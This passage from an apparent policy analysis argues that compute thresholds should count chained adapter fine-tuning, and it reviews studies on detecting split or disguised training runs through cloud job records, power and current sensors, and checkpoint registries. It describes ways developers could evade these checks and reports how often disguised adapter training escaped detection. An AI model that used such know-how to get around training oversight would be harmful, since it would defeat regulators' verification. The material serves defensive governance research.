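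This supports light treatment for ordinary adapter jobs, but not leaving them uncapped. An absolute threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, below which the rules don't apply, would exempt such a job with room to spare. It could also cover full-rank fine-tuning, so the law wouldn't have to define an adapter. The capacity limit doesn't apply to a chain of merged adapters, since each new one starts empty, and it hardly restrains reinforcement learning. The threshold therefore has to apply to the developer's total compute on one base model, not to each adapter.

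Any minimum based on compute carries some risk. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a method called UL2R is an exception to the rule that small amounts of fine-tuning have small effects. It drastically improved results on later tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. This limitation of compute as a measure applies equally to adapters and full-rank training.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, doubts that thresholds are worth repairing. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, he argues that compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in start-ups and small companies. A higher threshold would miss capable models, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. His example is the original GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters and which models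 with eight billion matched on key tests 18 months later. He adds that models can gain ability after training by reasoning for longer before they answer, and the threshold doesn't count that compute. He accepts thresholds as a temporary way of reaching the few largest companies, but would rather see governments build institutions that can cope with AI than try to control its development.

These are serious objections to relying on any one number for long, and cumulative counting doesn't resolve any of them. They don't support an adapter exemption either, because if a threshold becomes less accurate each year, exempting a whole class of training makes it even less accurate. They do suggest that lawmakers shouldn't spend much effort on elaborate adjustments, such as converting every training technique into an equivalent number of FLOP. A plain total with a minimum is simple enough to be worth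 having even if it lasts only a few years.

Hyperdimensional also raises an objection much closer to the problem of chained runs. Developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. Proposed American rules would have made data centres identify customers who bought enough compute to train a large model, and Ball points out that a customer could stay below the limit at each site by dividing the work. He doesn't worry much about the leading companies doing this, but some other actor might. A chain of adapters divides the work over time instead of across sites, and either kind of division succeeds only against a rule that applies to each piece separately. The EU's threshold applies to a model's total compute, wherever and whenever the provider performed it, so the provider has to report the sum in either case. If a dishonest provider left out some of the pieces, a regulator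 would need evidence from outside the provider's own records.

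## Studies of detecting divided or disguised training

A regulator who doubts a developer's records could turn to the company that rents out the processors, to sensors on the hardware, or to copies of the model saved during training. Researchers have worked out in theory how to link a customer's successive jobs, and in 2026 several of them measured how well sensors detect training. None of the studies below tested a chain of merged adapters.

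### Linking one customer's jobs

In finance, structuring means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term compute structuring for dividing or altering a training run for the same purpose. A developer could divide a run over time, divide it among several providers at once, or disguise it as other work. Seferis and Fist consider division over time the most straightforward and affordable, because the technical work hardly changes. A chain of adapter runs would be an example, since each job starts from the weights the previous one produced.

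They conclude that regulators could probably detect all of this under five assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason or current position, according to Seferis and Fist |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | A run costs around $100 million and needs specialised data centres |
| Providers log each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use | They already collect most of this without reading the customer's code or data |
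| Providers know who their customers are | They already keep names, billing addresses and payment details |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator | Only partly in place |
| The developer wants the model within about 18 months | Frontier runs usually take about 100 days, and a slower developer falls behind |

Low-rank training does little to weaken the assumption about providers, because it saves memory but leaves most of the arithmetic.

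With these records, a regulator would link a customer's jobs as follows.

```
1. Label a job "training" if the customer declares it as training, or if
   its total operations, its speed and its network bandwidth all exceed
   set limits.
2. Label it "potentially training" if at least one of the three does.
3. Collect all the customer's jobs that have either label.
4. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs
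   that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
5. Inspect the customer if the sum passes the legal threshold, or if the
   sum divided by the elapsed time passes the speed limit.
```

For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the pieces of a larger run are still labeled. They would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of 1,000 H100s. Splitting the run into twenty consecutive jobs on one cluster doesn't lower this speed.

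The method links jobs by customer and date, not by examining the weights, so it would add up 20 adapter runs without anyone having to establish that each began where the last one ended, or whether the developer merged the adapters. An adapter run may need less bandwidth between machines than full-rank training, but it would still be labeled "potentially training" because of its total operations and speed. A customer with several large, unrelated jobs would also face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this drawback because few companies can afford frontier training, and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed run.

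The researchers say the method would fail in one case, when training is spread across several sites that exchange almost no data. Experiments on models of up to a billion parameters have cut the traffic about 500-fold, but the researchers expect traffic at frontier scale to remain visible even after a 1,000-fold cut. The parallel adapter methods described earlier also reduce traffic, so the limit on exchanged data would have to account for them.

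Seferis and Fist offer only an argument for the procedure. They did not run it on real job records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Shared reporting would also need cooperation between the United States, the EU and China.

The speed limit also stops being useful when the legal threshold is low. MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Spread over three years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rated speed of one H100, so a speed limit at that level would flag almost every customer who rents a few processors. The procedure is therefore suited to finding a divided frontier run, but it could not easily find a chain of adapters that adds 10²³ FLOP to an existing model, which is the case the treaty's lower limit is meant to cover.

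### When the developer owns the data centre

The procedure also needs a provider that is independent of the customer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a developer that is a state or has a state behind it, and whose conduct a rival state has to check. They rate the feasibility of dozens of possible checks. Checking the number of chips in a job is rated "Low", because a state is effectively the only customer of its own data centres and could divide a large job into smaller ones that look innocuous. They acknowledge that this signal is more useful to a cloud company, whose many customers are probably unrelated to one another.

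The two papers are therefore compatible. Knowing the customer helps only when a different party keeps the records. The customer and the record-keeper can also be the same party when a company trains its models in its own buildings.

For this situation, Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify what they can, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Nobody has to decide where one job ends and the next begins. But the unverified remainder must also be added up over time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month at its rated speed. If inspectors verified 97% of that, the remaining 3% would be about 8 × 10²², just under the treaty draft's post-training limit. Over twelve such months, the unverified operations would total more than nine times the limit.

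Honest jobs can also leave a large remainder. Developers often save memory by computing the same intermediate results twice, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. This is a natural choice for anyone who uses adapters because they are short of memory.

Power readings are useful for counting compute only when inspectors also have a good account of what the chips were supposed to be doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, because the energy used per operation varies so much with the type of work. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to as little as 0.059.

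Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting network bandwidth. Inspectors would confirm that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything else. Text answers to users would fit through the slow links, but the gradients of a large training run would not. They rate this "High" and think it could be ready in under a year, but warn that progress in distributed training may defeat it. Adapters are much smaller than full gradients, so the limit would have to be strict enough to block them too.

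### What sensors can recognize

The case for linking cloud jobs assumes that a provider can recognize training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the case fails if customers can disguise training as other work. They tested whether training can be recognized from counters built into Nvidia chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. The operator's software reads these counters, so a verifier could trust the readings only if the hardware were tamper-resistant.

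Two later studies avoid that problem by measuring the current with a coil clamped around a chip's power cable: Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) and Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026).

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia processor, up to eight in a machine | One Nvidia H200 | One Nvidia H200 |
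| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 processor-hours | 930 undisguised and 680 disguised, five seconds each | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Models | Up to 70 billion parameters in training | 17 models, 4 to 21 billion parameters | One model, 168 million parameters |
| Main result | 98.2% of windows classified correctly | 97% of undisguised recordings classified correctly | All undisguised training windows flagged |
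| Adapter training included | 42 runs | 170 recordings | Some runs |

The sensors can distinguish training from ordinary use because answering a user takes only a forward pass, while training also requires a backward pass and an optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimizer update the easiest part to recognize, because memory speed limits it and the chip draws noticeably less current during it. On models that were not in its training data, their classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95% when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so an inspector might manage with cheaper equipment.

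Disguise made little difference in most of the tests, but it made adapter training harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of the hardest disguised adapter cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught between 48% and 88%, and an extra test raised that to at least 98%. Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the disguised training he recorded, but he did not record the adapter disguise that was hardest to detect in the earlier studies.

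False alarms matter as much as missed runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would flag about 88 of the 2,880 half-minute windows on a chip that served users all day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate. Kimpson's method raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, and it raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was active for only half an hour of that time, so the rate on a busy chip could be much higher.

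#### Checking work against a declaration

Unlike the other two, Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. It follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors first record the chip doing the work its operator has declared, such as answering requests, and software later flags anything that departs from those recordings. In a day of recordings, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

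An alarm from this monitor means that a workload is undeclared, not necessarily that it is training. Undeclared scientific computing set it off almost continuously, and so did a training run that discarded all its updates and therefore changed no model. If the first recordings are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them, the monitor may miss training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

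#### Measuring a whole building

A frontier run uses thousands of processors, so putting a coil on every cable would be difficult. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether one meter for the whole facility would be enough. Processors that train together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. In simulations of a meter that takes two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

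The method has not yet been tested on measured power from a real data centre. The simulated facility ran four fine-tuning jobs in the background whether or not a large training run was present, so the method treats small fine-tuning jobs as part of normal operation and looks for one dominant run. An adapter run large enough to dominate a data centre might produce a similar rhythm, but the simulation included no adapter training.

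### Telling an adapter run from full training

All three teams that took recordings from real chips put adapter training and full fine-tuning in the same class. That is the right choice for a rule that counts both, and the results suggest that a verifier could recognize undisguised adapter training as training. An adapter exemption would require the verifier to distinguish adapter training from full fine-tuning, and none of the teams measured how well a sensor can do that.

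It may be possible to tell adapter training from full fine-tuning by the current. An adapter has far fewer numbers to update, so its optimizer update is shorter and leaves a briefer trace. In one of Kimpson's side experiments, when the recordings of permitted work included some full fine-tuning, the monitor stopped flagging a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all of an adapter run. The software apparently distinguished the two, though this rests on one run of each kind with a very small model. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, which include 170 of adapter training and 170 of full fine-tuning on the same 17 models. Another team could use them to test whether the two can be told apart, without needing any new hardware.

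Even a perfect result would leave the main problem unsolved, because five seconds of current don't show which weights a run started from or how long it will last. A hobbyist's only adapter run and the fiftieth run in a chain could produce the same trace. GaLore adds a further complication because it updates the full weights and might look like full training, while its equivalent adapter form might not. None of the three teams recorded GaLore or ReLoRA runs.

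An exemption would also weaken monitoring of the kind Kimpson tested. If adapter training were permitted, inspectors would have to include it in the recordings of permitted work, and the monitor would then have no basis for flagging an adapter run of any size. Chip-hours would be the verifier's only warning that an exempt activity had grown very large.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a monitor could watch for changes in the chip's memory, because training changes a model's weights. They rate this check "Medium" and say it is unclear how anyone would build it or how reliable it would be. Adapter training would be hard to detect this way, since nearly all the stored weights stay frozen until the developer merges the adapter.

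### Comparing successive checkpoints

Unlike a single trace of current, a chain of runs leaves behind a series of checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep a registry of these checkpoints, together with the data, settings and random seeds of each run. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and confirm that they get the same weights. This check would reveal practically everything about a run, including whether it used an adapter. They think the registry could be ready within a year. They allow one to five years for the re-running, because weights and code are among a developer's most sensitive secrets and both sides must be confident that the facility won't leak them.

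The registry would also allow a simple test for missing runs. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing hashes to confirm that a model in use is the one that came out of a verified training run. The same comparison would work between consecutive runs in a chain. If the weights at the start of run 8 don't match those at the end of run 7, they were changed in between and the developer did not declare it.

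Whether someone could detect a chain from the weights is a separate question. The total change to a matrix is the sum of the changes between consecutive checkpoints.

```
Wₙ − W₀  =  (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁)
```

Suppose a developer merges a rank-128 adapter into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix before saving each checkpoint. The difference between consecutive checkpoints then has a rank of at most 128, which an inspector could recognize. After 32 merges, the difference between the first and last checkpoints could reach full rank, and its rank would no longer distinguish the chain of merges from ordinary training. The inspector therefore needs the checkpoints in between. For GaLore, they would have to be very close together, because in the earlier example its updates could add up to a full-rank change within 800 steps.

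In a real checkpoint, rounding adds a small error to every stored weight. These errors usually have full rank, so an inspector would look for a steep drop in the singular values after the 128th, not for exact zeros. The closest evidence that this can work comes from the ReLoRA paper, whose plots for a 350-million-parameter model show visibly different singular values after training with one adapter, with three merged adapters and at full rank. But Lialin and colleagues knew how each model had been trained and were not trying to identify an unknown one.

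Rank also doesn't indicate how much compute a developer used, since a developer can train an adapter of any rank on any amount of text. The size of the change might be a better guide, but none of these studies relates it to the amount of training. Checkpoints could show that a developer had changed a model many times, and how, but measuring the compute would still require counting chip-hours or re-running part of the work.

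Both questions would be cheap to study with models as small as those in the earlier comparisons. A team could train models with known numbers of merge cycles and tokens, saving checkpoints at several intervals and in the number formats developers use. It could then give the checkpoints to people who don't know how each model was made.
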